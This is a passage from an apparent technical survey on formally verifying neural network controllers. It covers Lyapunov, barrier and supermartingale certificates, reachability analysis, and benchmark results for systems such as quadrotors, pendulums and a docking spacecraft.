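Here c₂ is the level to certify, and c₁ excludes a small set around the equilibrium. A piece passes if the bounds prove any one of the three parts on the whole piece. For example, V is at least 3.125 on [2.5, 3], so with c₂ = 1.125 the sign of V̇ there doesn't matter. Pieces that straddle the surface V = c₂ usually need a proof that V̇ < 0, or more splitting.

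Some controllers could be trained only after this change. *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback* compares the two requirements on a planar quadrotor with six state variables. When V had to fall throughout the box, a gradient search could always find violations during training. With the "or" statement, training produced a controller that α,β-CROWN could verify.

The statement covers only states inside the box, so the proof must also check that no run leaves through the box's sides. For the cart on a damped spring, with V = x₁² + x₁x₂ + x₂² on the square where both coordinates lie between −1 and 1, this check lets the proof cover more of the square. The earlier proof stopped at V = 0.75, where the sublevel set first touches the square's edge, and covered about two thirds of the square. But touching the edge is harmless if the motion there points inward. On the right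 edge, x₁ = 1, the cart moves inward when x₂ < 0. For any level below 1, every point of the sublevel set on that edge has x₂ < 0, and the other three edges also pass the check. The part of the sublevel set inside the square is then forward invariant and covers about 80% of the square. At level 1.2, the set would include (1, 0.1), where the cart moves right and leaves the square.

In discrete time, the verifier checks the next state x⁺ directly. For every x in the box, it must prove

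(V(x⁺) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x) and x⁺ is in the box) or V(x) ≥ ρ,

where ρ is the certified level and κ > 0 sets how fast V must fall.

A barrier condition becomes an "or" statement in the same way. "Ḃ < 0 wherever B = 0" means that at every state in the box

B(x) < 0 or B(x) > 0 or Ḃ(x) < 0.

The drone's barrier is B = x₁² − 3x₂² − 1, and with u = −x its derivative is Ḃ = −2x₁² + 6x₂². On the piece with x₁ in [1.5, 2] and x₂ in [0, 0.5], B is at least 0.5, so the piece passes without a check of Ḃ. On the piece with x₁ in [1, 1.25] and x₂ in [0, 0.25], B may be zero, but Ḃ is at most −1.6, so this piece passes too. The larger piece with x₁ in [3, 4] and x₂ in [1, 2] is inconclusive because B lies between −4 and 12 and Ḃ between −26 and 6, so the verifier has to split it. The verifier must also show that B ≤ 0 at every initial state in the box and B > 0 at every unsafe state in the box. Here too, runs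 must stay in the box, and this drone's clearly do because it always flies toward the centre.

Li and colleagues use the opposite sign convention and a box that contains the whole safe set h ≥ 0, so they need no separate edge check. Their condition is dh/dt ≥ −ch or h < 0, with c > 0. It also works for control barrier functions. If the input enters linearly and its limits form a polygon or polytope, the best input is always at a corner, so for a planar quadrotor with two rotors the verifier only has to consider four corners. Li and colleagues also cite a 2025 paper by Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues that applies linear bound propagation to neural control barrier functions. They consider such specialised methods effective for the certificates they were designed for but harder to transfer to others.

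### Training networks that are easy to bound

The 2024 work on state and output feedback trained the controller and V together on violations found by gradient search, and ran the verifier only after training. The controller is built so that its output at the target makes the target an equilibrium, whatever the weights. Verification took 33 seconds for a pendulum and 1.1 hours for the planar quadrotor. A harder version, in which the quadrotor estimates its state from six laser range measurements, has eight dimensions and took 8.9 hours. α,β-CROWN also verified networks trained by an earlier method faster than that method's mixed-integer verifier, taking 129 seconds instead of 448 for a cart-pole (a cart balancing a pole).

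Training on individual violations can remove nearly all of them but still leave the network's bounds loose. In *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2024) put the bounds into the loss instead. They divide the box into pieces, compute an upper bound on the violation over each piece, and train the networks to push these bounds below zero, which is possible because the bounds are differentiable in the weights. After each pass through the data, they split every piece that still fails. They also reward a large sublevel set, since otherwise training could satisfy the condition by shrinking the set to almost nothing.

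If every bound reaches zero or below, the condition holds everywhere in the box. In practice, between 94% and nearly 100% of the pieces pass by the end of training. α,β-CROWN then splits the rest further, starting from the pieces that training has already made:

| Discrete-time system | Dimensions | Certified volume, training on violations | Certified volume, certified training | Verification time, training on violations | Verification time, certified training |
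|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, weak motor | 2 | 187 | 458 | 25 s | 2.2 s |
| Cart-pole | 4 | – | 1.35 | – | 2.7 s |
| Planar quadrotor | 6 | 3.29 | 54.4 | 1.1 h | 49 s |
| Planar quadrotor, laser sensor | 8 | 6.7 × 10⁻⁹ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ | 8.9 h | 0.8 h |

The volumes mix metres, radians and speeds, so only comparisons within a row are informative. Even those can exaggerate growth in high dimensions. The quadrotor's certified region grew 16-fold in volume, but stretching it by about 60% along each of its six coordinates would have the same effect. The new region still fills only about 1% of the box.

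For the planar quadrotor, verification became 80 times as fast, or 27 times if the verifier doesn't reuse the pieces from training. The 2026 tutorial by Li and colleagues reports only a fivefold speedup for this system and doesn't describe the comparison. Certified training is often slower, and took 1.5 hours for the quadrotor, but Shi and colleagues found that it gave the lowest total time on their largest problem. None of these tasks has obstacles, though the set-based training of barrier certificates described in the first section applies a similar idea to safety.

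### Learning where the region of attraction ends

A Lyapunov function can be valid and still certify only a small part of the true region of attraction. In the 1960s Zubov's work became known for a stricter condition that identifies the whole region. His function W is zero at the equilibrium, lies between 0 and 1 elsewhere in the region, approaches 1 at its edge, and satisfies

∇W(x) · f(x) = −Ψ(x)(1 − W(x)),

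where f is the closed loop and Ψ is positive away from the equilibrium. For dx/dt = −x + x³, the function W = x² works with Ψ = 2x², since 2x(−x + x³) = −2x²(1 − x²). It reaches 1 at x = ±1, exactly where runs stop converging to zero.

*Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling* uses this equation to train a controller and a certificate together in continuous time. W also marks where the region ends, so the method can draw training states from both sides of the estimated edge. It starts with a small box and enlarges it to include every state that converging simulated runs visit. A second stage retrains on violations.

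α,β-CROWN then checks the "or" statement with levels c₁ and c₂. If it finds a violation near one of the two levels, it moves that level just past the violating state and carries on. The pieces it has already proved remain valid, because the new levels leave fewer states to check. Earlier methods restarted the verifier for each level they tried.

The new method verified each of six two-dimensional systems in three to four seconds, while dReal took between 114 seconds and 11 hours. On the four-dimensional cart-pole, the new method took 21 hours and dReal returned no answer. The certified region for the cart-pole had an average volume of 306, compared with 0.93 for certified training in the same study. This comparison favors the new method, because certified training was limited to a box with a volume of 16 and could not have certified a larger region.

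For the planar quadrotor, α,β-CROWN proved only that one sublevel set is forward invariant, by checking a thin shell around it. Even this proof took 58 hours, and it does not show that the quadrotor converges. The reported volumes for the three six-dimensional systems are based on searches that found no violations.

The same study found a basic error in the continuous-time controllers released with an earlier paper, *Actor-Critic Physics-informed Neural Lyapunov Control*. They do not produce the control input needed to hold the system at the target. For a mass that must come to rest at a point, the required force is zero, but the network outputs 0.37 there. The target is therefore not an equilibrium, and no valid proof can show that runs converge to it. A check that leaves out a neighbourhood of the target can miss this error, so the study's own controllers are built to output the correct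 value at the target.

### Regions of attraction that avoid obstacles

Serry, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Domains of Attraction for Discrete-Time Nonlinear Systems*, build obstacles into the Zubov function. They seek the *safe region of attraction*, the set of all states from which runs converge to the equilibrium and stay in a given safe set. This is the largest initial set for which the stable-while-avoid claim is true. They consider systems x⁺ = f(x) with an equilibrium at zero that nearby runs approach exponentially fast.

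The idea is to charge each run a cost that is finite only if the run does both things. Up to a constant factor, which their examples set to the length of the time step, the cost of the run x₀, x₁, x₂, … is

J(x₀) = Σ γ(xₖ)|xₖ|²

The weight γ is at least 1 at safe states, grows without limit as the state approaches an obstacle, and is infinite inside the obstacle. If the safe states are those with g(x) < 1, one suitable choice is γ = 1 + 1/(1 − g(x)).

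If a run enters an obstacle, that one state makes its total cost J infinite. A run that stays safe but doesn't converge also has infinite cost, because the terms of the sum don't shrink to zero. If a run converges safely, its distance to the equilibrium eventually shrinks geometrically, so the sum is finite. The function W = 1 − e^(−J) is therefore below 1 on the safe region of attraction and equals 1 everywhere else.

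Since J(x) is the cost of the current state plus J(x⁺), W satisfies

1 − W(x) = e^(−γ(x)|x|²) · (1 − W(x⁺)).

At every state in the safe region other than the equilibrium, the exponential is below 1, so W falls at each step. W is therefore a Lyapunov function, and its sublevel sets for levels below 1 contain no unsafe states. As the level approaches 1, these sets grow to fill the safe region. A single function can therefore certify both stability and avoidance over as large a share of the safe region as one likes.

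Serry and colleagues prove that W is the new equation's only bounded solution that is zero and continuous at the equilibrium. Unlike an earlier equation for the same purpose, the new one does not contain a minimum, which would make gradient-based training harder, and its theory does not require the safe set to be bounded.

They train a network W_N to satisfy the equation at sampled states and to match costs computed from simulated runs. As with any ordinary loss, this proves nothing, so they verify the region in three steps:

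1. *Near the equilibrium.* They linearise the system, as in the previous section, to get a quadratic Lyapunov function V_P = xᵀPx and a level c₁ for which every run starting with V_P ≤ c₁ is safe and converges.
2. *A larger ellipse.* A verifier shows that wherever c₁ ≤ V_P ≤ c₂, the state is safe and V_P falls by at least a fixed amount ε per step.
3. *The network's region.* For two levels w₁ < w₂, a verifier shows that the set W_N ≤ w₁ lies inside the ellipse V_P ≤ c₂, and that the ellipse lies inside the set W_N ≤ w₂. It also shows that wherever w₁ ≤ W_N ≤ w₂, the state is safe, the next state stays in the box, and W_N falls by at least ε.

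A run that starts with W_N ≤ w₂ reaches W_N ≤ w₁ within about (w₂ − w₁)/ε steps. It is then inside the ellipse, where convergence follows from V_P. W_N may rise again near the equilibrium, but this does not affect the proof, because the run stays in the ellipse, which lies inside the certified set. The proof establishes convergence to the equilibrium itself, whereas the two-stage method establishes convergence only to a small set around it.

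Serry and colleagues tested the method on three systems:

| System | Dimensions | Obstacles | dReal | α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversed Van der Pol oscillator | 2 | one disc | 402 s | 358 s |
| Two-machine power system | 2 | two discs | 3,491 s | 295 s |
| Two-generator power system | 4 | none | no result in 7 days | verified |

dReal ran on ordinary processors and α,β-CROWN on a GPU, so the times compare whole set-ups and not just algorithms. Most of the time for α,β-CROWN went into restarting it for each new level.

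The oscillator shows why a neural certificate is useful here. Its disc has a radius of 0.25 and is centred at (1, 1), and the quadratic function is

V_P = 16.39x₁² + 11.40x₂² − 11.14x₁x₂.

The ellipse would fit inside the box up to a level of 85, but the largest safe level is c₂ = 11.14, where the ellipse touches the disc and covers only about 8% of the box. A disc also limits the ellipse in the two-machine system. A network's sublevel sets can bend around an obstacle, and in both cases the region certified using the network is larger than the ellipse. The paper shows these regions only in plots and gives no areas.

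These are full stable-while-avoid proofs, but only for the states at the time steps. Suppose the drone's position is recorded each time its distance to the target halves, so that x⁺ = x/2. A drone at (2.8, 0) is next recorded at (1.4, 0). Both points are outside the pillar, which extends from 1.5 to 2.5 along this line, so W is below 1 at (2.8, 0) even though the drone flies through the pillar. The oscillator's time step is much shorter, at 0.1. Near its disc, the state moves roughly 0.15 per step, and a straight line between two safe points that far apart can cut about 0.01 into the disc. Enlarging the obstacle by a suitable margin before the proof would deal with this.

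None of the three systems has a neural controller. The network is only the certificate, and f is a short formula. The conditions would have the same form if f included a controller, and α,β-CROWN can process such a combination, but Serry and colleagues leave systems with control inputs to future work. The tests show that the method can certify safe regions around simple obstacles in two dimensions, but not how much computation a neural controller would add.

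A follow-up by Serry, Fitzsimmons and Liu (2026), *Safe and Robust Domains of Attraction for Discrete-Time Systems*, adds disturbances within known limits. Different disturbances can lead from the same state to different next states, so the new cost follows the whole set of possible states instead of a single run. A steady wind, for example, may keep a drone from settling exactly at its target, so runs must instead converge to a set that no allowed disturbance can push them out of. They may approach this set more slowly than exponentially. *Set-Based Value Function Characterization and Neural Approximation of Stabilization Domains* (2026) covers systems with limited control inputs.

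### The largest systems so far

In these studies, the largest proof of convergence for a neural controller covers eight dimensions and is for the planar quadrotor with a laser sensor. The proof is in discrete time and includes no obstacles beyond what the stability condition excludes. The largest continuous-time system was the four-dimensional cart-pole, and the examples with disc-shaped obstacles had two dimensions. The mixed-integer method in the previous section reached twelve dimensions, but only for a deliberately small region and a network that approximated the quadrotor.

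Splitting is the main obstacle to verifying higher-dimensional systems. α,β-CROWN examined 154 million pieces for the six-dimensional quadrotor and 2.7 billion for the eight-dimensional one. A uniform grid of 2.7 billion pieces would have only about 15 divisions per coordinate. At that resolution, a twelve-dimensional system would need about 50,000 times as many pieces, and the running time would grow from 0.8 hours to between four and five years. This estimate is rough because a verifier splits some areas much more finely than others, but faster hardware alone would not close such a gap.

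Shi and colleagues suggest splitting on the networks' internal neurons during training, as well as on the state. The number of cases would then depend more on the networks than on the dimension of the state. α,β-CROWN can already split neurons during verification, though a large network has many neurons to split. For continuous-time systems, tighter bounds on the product of gradient and velocity would also help, because each region could be larger.

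No sound verifier could prove the two-stage study's certificate for the twelve-dimensional quadrotor, even with unlimited time, because the certificate is false. Longer gradient searches found states where V does not decrease. The controller may well be stable, since more than a million simulated runs from the claimed region all converged.

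## Reachable sets and combined certificates for controllers trained by reinforcement learning

A Lyapunov proof covers every state in a region, including many that no run from the initial set visits, while *reachability analysis* follows only those runs. Everett (2021), in *Neural Network Verification in Control*, defines the forward reachable set as all the states the closed loop could enter in some time interval. For a neural controller, this set is usually too complicated to compute exactly, so tools compute a larger set that is guaranteed to contain it.

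### Enclosing all runs step by step

For a discrete-time closed loop x⁺ = g(x), the procedure is:

1. Enclose the initial set in a simple shape, such as a box X₀.
2. Bound g(x) over all x in X₀, for example with the linear bounds from the previous section. This gives a box X₁ that contains every possible next state.
3. Repeat from X₁ to get X₂, X₃ and so on.
4. Check that no box touches the unsafe set. To prove that runs reach the goal, also check that one of the boxes lies entirely inside it.

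Li and colleagues call this chain of boxes a reachable tube. If the tube doesn't touch the obstacle, every run avoids the obstacle, at least at the time steps the tube covers. If a box touches the obstacle, the result is "unknown", because the overlapping part of the box may contain no state that a run can reach.

Any excess in one box carries over to the next. Suppose the drone with u = −x follows x⁺ = x + 0.1u in steps of 0.1 seconds and starts between 1.9 and 2.1 metres from the target along one axis. The true range of positions shrinks by 10% per step, but interval arithmetic puts the next position between 1.69 and 1.91 metres, a range 10% wider than before. After 50 steps, the true range is a millimetre wide and the enclosure is more than 23 metres wide.

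Linear bounds avoid this error and give x⁺ = 0.9x exactly, but the shape of the box causes another error. The undamped spring from an earlier section rotates any set of states around the origin without changing its size. After an eighth of a turn, a square stands on its corner, and the smallest upright square that contains it is √2 times as wide. If the set is enclosed this way after every eighth of a turn, the square is 16 times as wide after a full turn, although the true set is back where it started. Many tools therefore use shapes that can turn or bend with the set, such as polytopes or sets described by polynomials.

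Splitting the initial set also helps, and Everett describes a way to avoid unnecessary splits. Random simulations first give a minimum extent for the true reachable set. A piece of the initial set needs no further splitting if its enclosure lies within that extent.

### From a finite time to all time

A tube covers a fixed length of time. The faulty constant-speed drone from the section on certificates, which hits the pillar after 3.5 seconds, would pass a three-second check. A longer tube would reveal that crash, but no finite tube can prove convergence, which is a claim about unlimited time.

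The proof can cover all time if the last enclosure lies inside a set that a certificate has shown to be safe and forward invariant. Take the drone with u = −x that starts within 0.5 metres of (0, 2). As shown earlier, V = |x|² alone cannot prove these flights safe. A short tube shows that every run is within 1.4 metres of the target after 0.6 seconds. Until then, x₁ never exceeds 0.5, so the drone stays clear of the pillar, which begins at x₁ = 1.5. From then on, V proves that the drone converges to the target and stays within 1.4 metres of it, which completes the proof of the stable-while-avoid claim.

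A tube can sometimes prove safety for all time without a certificate. If the enclosure at some step lies inside the initial set, every run has returned to the initial set by that step, so the tube also contains all later states. This doesn't prove convergence, because the runs may cycle forever.

### Results on shared benchmarks

ARCH-COMP, an annual friendly competition, tests reachability tools on closed loops with neural controllers. In *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026) describe this year's results for four tools on 12 benchmarks. Most of the plants move in continuous time, while the network updates its output at fixed intervals. The tools also bound the plant's motion between updates. The networks have at most a thousand neurons and five hidden layers.

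Between them, the tools proved or refuted the claims in ten benchmarks, although in one of these, on aircraft collision avoidance, they had to fix how the pilot responds to advisories. The table shows some of the harder cases, with the time each successful proof took:

| Benchmark | States | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation, standard training | 4 | 412 s | 135 s | not proved |
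| Navigation, set-based training | 4 | 2.3 s | 22 s | 7.6 s |
| Double pendulum, less robust controller | 4 | unknown | 67 s | 825 s |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 33 s | 3,466 s | unknown |
| Cart-pole | 4 | 227 s, smaller initial set | unknown | – |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | unknown | – | unknown |

The navigation task is the only one with an obstacle in the robot's path. The robot starts in a square of width 0.2 around (3, 3), must avoid a square obstacle between 1 and 2 on both axes, and must be near the origin after six seconds. The task has two controllers, both trained by *reinforcement learning*, which adjusts a network by trial and error to increase a numerical reward. The standard controller learned from single states and the other from whole sets of states. CORA verified the set-trained controller about 180 times as fast as the standard one. CROWN-Reach had to split the initial set into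 640 pieces for the standard controller and 25 for the set-trained one. These are complete reach-while-avoid proofs for neural controllers, but they cover only the first six seconds.

CORA's quadrotor result is remarkable next to the attempts at twelve-dimensional Lyapunov proofs, which took days or failed, but it proves a much narrower claim. Only six of the twelve state variables vary at the start, each by up to 0.4 in either direction, and the quadrotor must bring its altitude to within 0.06 of a target and hold it there until five seconds have passed. JuliaReach proved this only for an initial set one hundredth as wide in each dimension.

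The cart-pole controller acts every 0.02 seconds, so verifying a claim about ten seconds of motion involves 500 updates, and the overestimates can grow at each one. CORA succeeded after each side of the initial set was shrunk to 40% of its original length, which leaves less than 3% of the set's volume.

In the docking task, a spacecraft approaches another one and must obey a speed limit that becomes stricter as it gets closer:

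speed ≤ 0.2 + 2n · distance, with n = 0.001027 per second.

Simulations suggest that the controller obeys this limit for the required 40 seconds, but CORA's enclosure grew far too large to prove it. Sasaki and colleagues attribute this to the nonlinear speed limit. The initial set also leaves very little room for overestimates. It includes a state in which the spacecraft is 99 metres away and moving at 0.396 metres per second, where the limit is 0.403. JuliaReach found a proof with the range of initial velocities halved.

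Tools can also refute claims, as three of them did for a twelve-state airplane. CORA searches random simulations for a violation, then computes a guaranteed enclosure around the violating run, because an ordinary simulation contains numerical errors. The benchmarks were the same as in 2025, and the set of solved problems hardly changed. The main improvement was in speed, with JuliaReach now needing 14 minutes for the double pendulum instead of 40.

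### Certifying a spacecraft controller

Mandal and colleagues worked on the docking problem at much shorter distances and proved more about it. Their 12-kilogram spacecraft has thrusters that push with up to 1 newton along each axis. It starts at rest in a square around the other spacecraft and must reach a 0.7-metre-wide square at the centre. The unsafe set contains every state that breaks the speed limit and every position more than a metre outside the starting square.

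Reinforcement learning alone produced controllers that nearly always docked but often flew too fast. In 4,000 simulated runs per network, a network with two hidden layers of 32 neurons each docked every time but obeyed the speed limit in only 5% of runs. A network with 64 neurons per layer docked safely in every run. Most of these networks needed at least 50 steps to dock, and checking whole runs directly would require a copy of the network for each step, which is more than current verifiers can handle.

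Checking a certificate requires reasoning about only one step of the system at a time. Mandal and colleagues use the discrete-time reach-while-avoid conditions given earlier. V must be at most β on the initial set and at least α > β on the unsafe set. From any state outside the goal where V ≤ β, V must fall by at least ε per step. They train the controller and V together until the loss on the samples is zero. Marabou, a sound and complete verifier for ReLU networks, then searches for violations. If it finds one, they add nearby states to the training data and repeat.

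The orbital equations are linear and both networks use ReLU, so the conditions are piecewise linear apart from the speed limit. Mandal and colleagues replace the limit with a slightly stricter, piecewise linear one. They also keep the networks small, with two hidden layers of 20 neurons for the controller and two of 30 for V.

Training V as an ordinary network rarely worked, so they introduced *filtering*. A few lines of code around the network set V to −10 in the goal and 1.2 in the unsafe set. Since β is 1 and α is barely larger, the condition on the unsafe set holds automatically. Filtering also makes training easier near the goal. Without it, an untrained network might give goal states a high value, and a step into the goal would count as a violation even though the spacecraft is supposed to go there.

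### Chaining several certificates

Filtering was not enough for larger starting squares, so Mandal and colleagues built the proof in stages. The largest one works as follows:

1. Train and verify a controller π₀ and certificate V₀ for starts within 3 metres of the centre along each axis.
2. Train π₁ and V₁ for starts within 5 metres. Their goal is not the dock itself but the set of safe states where V₀ ≤ β, from which π₀ is already known to dock. The original dock also counts as part of this goal.
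3. Repeat for 7, 9 and 11 metres, using the region certified in the previous stage as the new goal.

In flight, a switch picks the controller for the smallest stage that includes the starting position. When the spacecraft enters that stage's goal, the switch activates the next controller inward. Each stage takes a finite number of steps, and the stage number can only fall, so the spacecraft eventually docks. It also stays safe, because each inner stage avoids everything the full task forbids.

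Each verification query contains only the current controller, the current certificate, and the previous certificate. Defining the goal as the union of all earlier regions would enlarge the goal, but each new stage would add another network to the query.

The table shows how many of five attempts succeeded within 12 hours. For chains, it shows the success rate of the last stage and the shortest total time:

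| Starting square | Plain certificate | Filtered certificate | Chain of filtered certificates |
|---|---|---|---|
| ±1 m | 1 | 5 | – |
| ±2 m | 0 | 5 | – |
| ±3 m | 0 | 2 | 5 (2 stages, 2.4 h) |
| ±4 m | 0 | 0 | 5 (2 stages, 1.6 h) |
| ±5 m | 0 | 0 | 5 (2 stages, 1.8 h) |
| ±11 m | – | – | 5 (5 stages, 5.7 h) |

The total times count only the fastest attempt at each stage, so the five attempts together used several times as much computation. The chain for 11 metres also depends on a certificate for 3 metres that three of five attempts failed to produce.

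The proof that the spacecraft arrives is valid but gives almost no information about when. If ψ is the lowest value of V, each stage takes at most (β − ψ)/ε steps. With β = 1, ψ no higher than −10 and ε = 10⁻⁷, that bound is at least 110 million steps, or about three and a half years at one step per second. Such a small ε also leaves almost no margin for rounding error, since neighbouring single-precision numbers near 1 are about 10⁻⁷ apart.

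The task has no obstacle between the spacecraft and the dock, so Mandal and colleagues did not test whether such a chain works around one. The ring-of-drones argument doesn't rule this out, because switching makes the combined controller discontinuous.

### Methods that proved less

The same group tried several other methods on this problem. *Safe and Reliable Training of Learning-Based Aerospace Controllers* (Mandal, Amir and colleagues) reports one partial success, with *k-induction*, which starts from an arbitrary state in a region and checks whether a property holds after k steps. They wanted to show that the distance to the dock falls, but the spacecraft sometimes has to move away first. They therefore proved that after some number of steps either the distance or the speed has fallen by at least a fixed amount. Speed cannot keep falling forever, so the spacecraft must eventually get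 closer.

Marabou proved this for positions within 25 metres along each axis, after the group divided the area into 71 pieces. The number of steps ranged from 1 to 12, with a median of 3. Half of the pieces took less than two seconds each, and the slowest took 72 minutes. The original controller, with 256 neurons per layer, had failed this test because it sometimes drifted away from the dock for many steps. The group retrained a smaller network with a reward for reducing the *Manhattan distance* (the sum of the distances along the two axes), which the proof also used.

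This result does not prove docking, because the spacecraft could move away again after getting closer once. The group left the property that would rule this out to future work. The argument also depends on the spacecraft staying in the region that Marabou checked, and it does not cover the speed limit.

Other methods gave no guarantee:

- *Polar coordinates* turn the straight-line distance into a single variable, which simplifies the property, but they made the equations of motion too nonlinear to verify.
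- *Forward tubes* never led to a set that fitted inside the dock. *Backward tubes* start from the dock and look for states that lead into it, but the group struggled to find large enough sets.
- *Grid reachability* divides the state space into cells and draws an arrow from one cell to another if some state in the first can move to the second. If there are no cycles and no arrows out of the region, every run must reach the dock. The group found cycles even on finer grids, and every cell had a path out of the region.

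The grid failed because a path along its arrows can combine movements of different states. One state in cell A may move to cell B, and a different state in B may move back to A, even though no single run does both. A certificate avoids this problem because V assigns a value to each state instead of each cell.

Two studies from 2026 build on this work. *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems* returns to the docking problem, but with a standard linear controller to which the network adds only a bounded correction. *Neural Cooperative Reach-While-Avoid Certificates for Interconnected Systems*, by Zhou, Wu and Yang, extends the approach to groups of robots and vehicles. Wu also worked on the spacecraft proofs, which apply only at the time steps, and the new paper addresses this limitation.

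### What can happen between time steps

Suppose a vehicle moves at 10 metres per second and its position is checked every 0.1 seconds in a proof. It moves 1 metre between checks, so it can pass through a wall half a metre thick. If the wall extends from 0 to 0.5 metres, a step from −0.2 to 0.8 metres starts and ends at safe positions, so a discrete-time certificate could still hold.

A speed limit is enough to repair the proof. If the vehicle never exceeds speed v and the time step is T, every point on its path lies within vT/2 of its position at the nearest time step. So if the obstacle is enlarged by vT/2 on all sides and the vehicle avoids the enlarged obstacle at every time step, it also avoids the real obstacle between steps. In this example the margin is 0.5 metres and the wall becomes 1.5 metres thick, but the same margin closes any gap narrower than 1 metre between two obstacles.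 A time step of 0.01 seconds would reduce the margin to 5 centimetres, but a tube would need ten times as many steps to cover the same time.

The margin can also go into the certificate. If V changes by at most L per metre, it can rise between steps by at most LvT/2 above its value at the nearest step. The path is safe if α − β is larger than that. The spacecraft's filtered certificates don't meet this condition, because V jumps to 1.2 at the edge of the unsafe set. The danger is still small for this task, because thrust is constant during each one-second step and the velocity therefore changes almost linearly. The speed cannot peak noticeably between steps, and the spacecraft could exceed its speed limit by less than a millimetre per second.

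When the certificate's condition concerns a rate of change, the missing bound is on how much that rate can vary within a step. *Continuous-time Data-driven Barrier Certificate Synthesis* (2025) derives such a bound for barriers learned from sampled runs. Zhou and colleagues require V to fall faster in the discrete-time check than the continuous-time condition demands, by an extra

½T(L_V L_f + L_V̇)M + L_V e.

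L_V, L_f and L_V̇ limit how quickly V, the closed-loop velocity and V̇ change from one state to another. M is the largest possible velocity, and e is the error of the neural network that stands in for the plant. The part due to time steps shrinks in proportion to T, but the modelling error does not. Zhou and colleagues measure e at grid points, so a rigorous proof would also need a bound on the error between them. In one of their simulations, robots move at up to 1 metre per second, with time steps of 0.05 seconds, around obstacles at least 2 metres wide. A robot cannot cross the full width of an obstacle within one time step, but it could still clip the edge.

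A proof in continuous time has the opposite problem if it assumes that the controller reacts instantly. The drone with u = −x converges in continuous time, but if it updates its velocity only every 2.5 seconds, it moves to −1.5 times its previous position between updates and gets farther away each time. In one case from the ARCH results, faster updates cause the failure. Three tools proved that a pendulum controller meets its specification when it updates every 0.05 seconds, but the same network violates the specification under continuous updates, which the fourth tool, immrax, assumes.

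ArjomandBigdeli, Mata and Bak (2024) point out in *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* that more frequent updates can also make verification harder. For continuous updates, they replace the network with a piecewise linear model plus noise, and use a neural network verifier to check that the noise is large enough to cover the difference between the model and the network. When they applied this to an airplane that taxis using a camera, existing verifiers struggled with the check.

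## Probabilistic guarantees

The proofs so far have to hold for every disturbance the model allows. If the wind on the drone has a Gaussian distribution, no such proof exists, because gusts can be arbitrarily strong and a strong enough one pushes the drone into the pillar. We can still ask how likely a collision is.

The claim that the drone hits the pillar with probability at most 1% can mean two things. It may be a theorem that, from every state in the initial set, random gusts cause a crash with probability at most 1%. Or it may be an estimate from test flights, which holds with a stated confidence and only for starting states like those tested.

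### Functions that never rise on average

Consider a noisy closed loop x⁺ = f(x, θ), where θ is random, independent at each step, and has a known distribution. A *supermartingale certificate* is a function V ≥ 0 whose expected value never rises:

E[V(f(x, θ))] ≤ V(x) at every state outside the unsafe set.

V may increase along individual runs as long as it doesn't increase on average. Suppose V is at most 1 on the initial set and at least 100 on the unsafe set.

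1. Freeze each run when it first enters the unsafe set.
2. The average of V over all possible runs starts at or below 1 and never rises, so it is still at most 1 after any number of steps.
3. Let q be the probability that a run has frozen by then. Frozen runs have V ≥ 100 and all others have V ≥ 0, so the average is at least 100q.
4. Therefore 100q ≤ 1, and the chance of ever entering the unsafe set is at most 1%.

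For a start x₀ and an unsafe level c, the bound is V(x₀)/c. Probabilists know it as Ville's inequality.

The bound depends heavily on the choice of V. Suppose the drone's distance r to the target either halves or grows by 20% at each step, with equal probability. The drone starts half a metre from the target, and the pillar begins at 1.5 metres. With V = r, V is multiplied by 0.85 on average at each step, and the bound on the crash probability is 1/3. The bound falls to 1/9 with V = r² and to about 2% with V = r^3.5. The true probability of getting 1.5 metres away is between 1% and 2%. With V = r⁴, V increases on average, so the proof fails.

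In continuous time, noise adds a term to the Lie derivative that depends on the curvature of V. For a drone with u = −x and constant random buffeting of strength σ, the expected rate of change of V = |x|² is −2|x|² + 2σ². This rate is positive within a distance σ of the target, so the drone never settles there. Given unlimited time, a rare sequence of gusts will also carry it into the pillar.

A proof can then cover a limited time instead. *Safety Certification for Stochastic Systems via Neural Barrier Functions* (Mathiesen, Calvert and Laurenti, 2022) uses a function B ≥ 0 that is at most γ on the initial set, is at least 1 on the unsafe set, and rises in expected value by at most β per step. The chance of reaching the unsafe set within H steps is then at most γ + βH. With γ = 0.001 and β = 0.00001, the bound is 1.1% for 1,000 steps, but for 100,000 steps it exceeds 100% and is useless.

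They check the condition on the expected value using branch and bound with linear bounds. They also split the noise into pieces and weight the bounds by the probability of each piece. Their networks had three hidden layers of 128 neurons. For a car model with three state variables, they certified a safety probability of 87%, while sum-of-squares methods gave no useful bound. On a two-dimensional polynomial system they certified 99.2%, against 68.1% for the best sum-of-squares result. On a linear system the two methods certified nearly equal probabilities, but sum-of-squares took minutes while theirs took hours.

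### Reaching the goal before failing

For a reach-while-avoid claim, V must fall on average by at least some ε > 0 per step at every state outside the goal where V ≤ 100. Since V can't become negative, a run that starts with V ≤ 1 is expected to last at most 1/ε steps before it enters the goal or V exceeds 100. The chance that V ever exceeds 100 is at most 1%, so the run reaches the goal safely with probability at least 99%.

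Cao and colleagues compared this condition with several others. In its standard form, it requires a set that no disturbance can push the system out of, and with Gaussian noise no bounded set qualifies. A *discounted* condition avoids this requirement. It uses a bounded function h that is at least p on the initial set, at most 1 on the goal and at most 0 outside the safe set. For some λ < 1, it also satisfies

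h(x) ≤ λ · E[h(f(x, θ))] at every safe state outside the goal.

Applying this inequality repeatedly from a start x₀ shows that h(x₀) is at most the expected value of λ^τ, where τ is the arrival time and runs that never arrive safely count as zero. Since λ^τ is at most 1, the probability of arriving safely is at least h(x₀), and so at least p. However, later arrivals add less to the expected value. With λ = 0.9999, a run that takes 1,000 steps contributes only about 0.90.

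The table shows how long Cao and colleagues needed to find and check small neural certificates for a linear system and a pendulum-like one, at different required success probabilities:

| Condition | Linear, 60% | Linear, 80% | Pendulum-like, 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate functions for permanent safety and arrival | failed | failed | failed |
| V falls on average by a fixed amount | 15 s | failed | – |
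| V falls on average by a fixed factor | 7 s | failed | – |
| Discounted condition | 21 s | 22 s | 174 s |
| Two linked functions in place of λ | 34 s | 33 s | 183 s |

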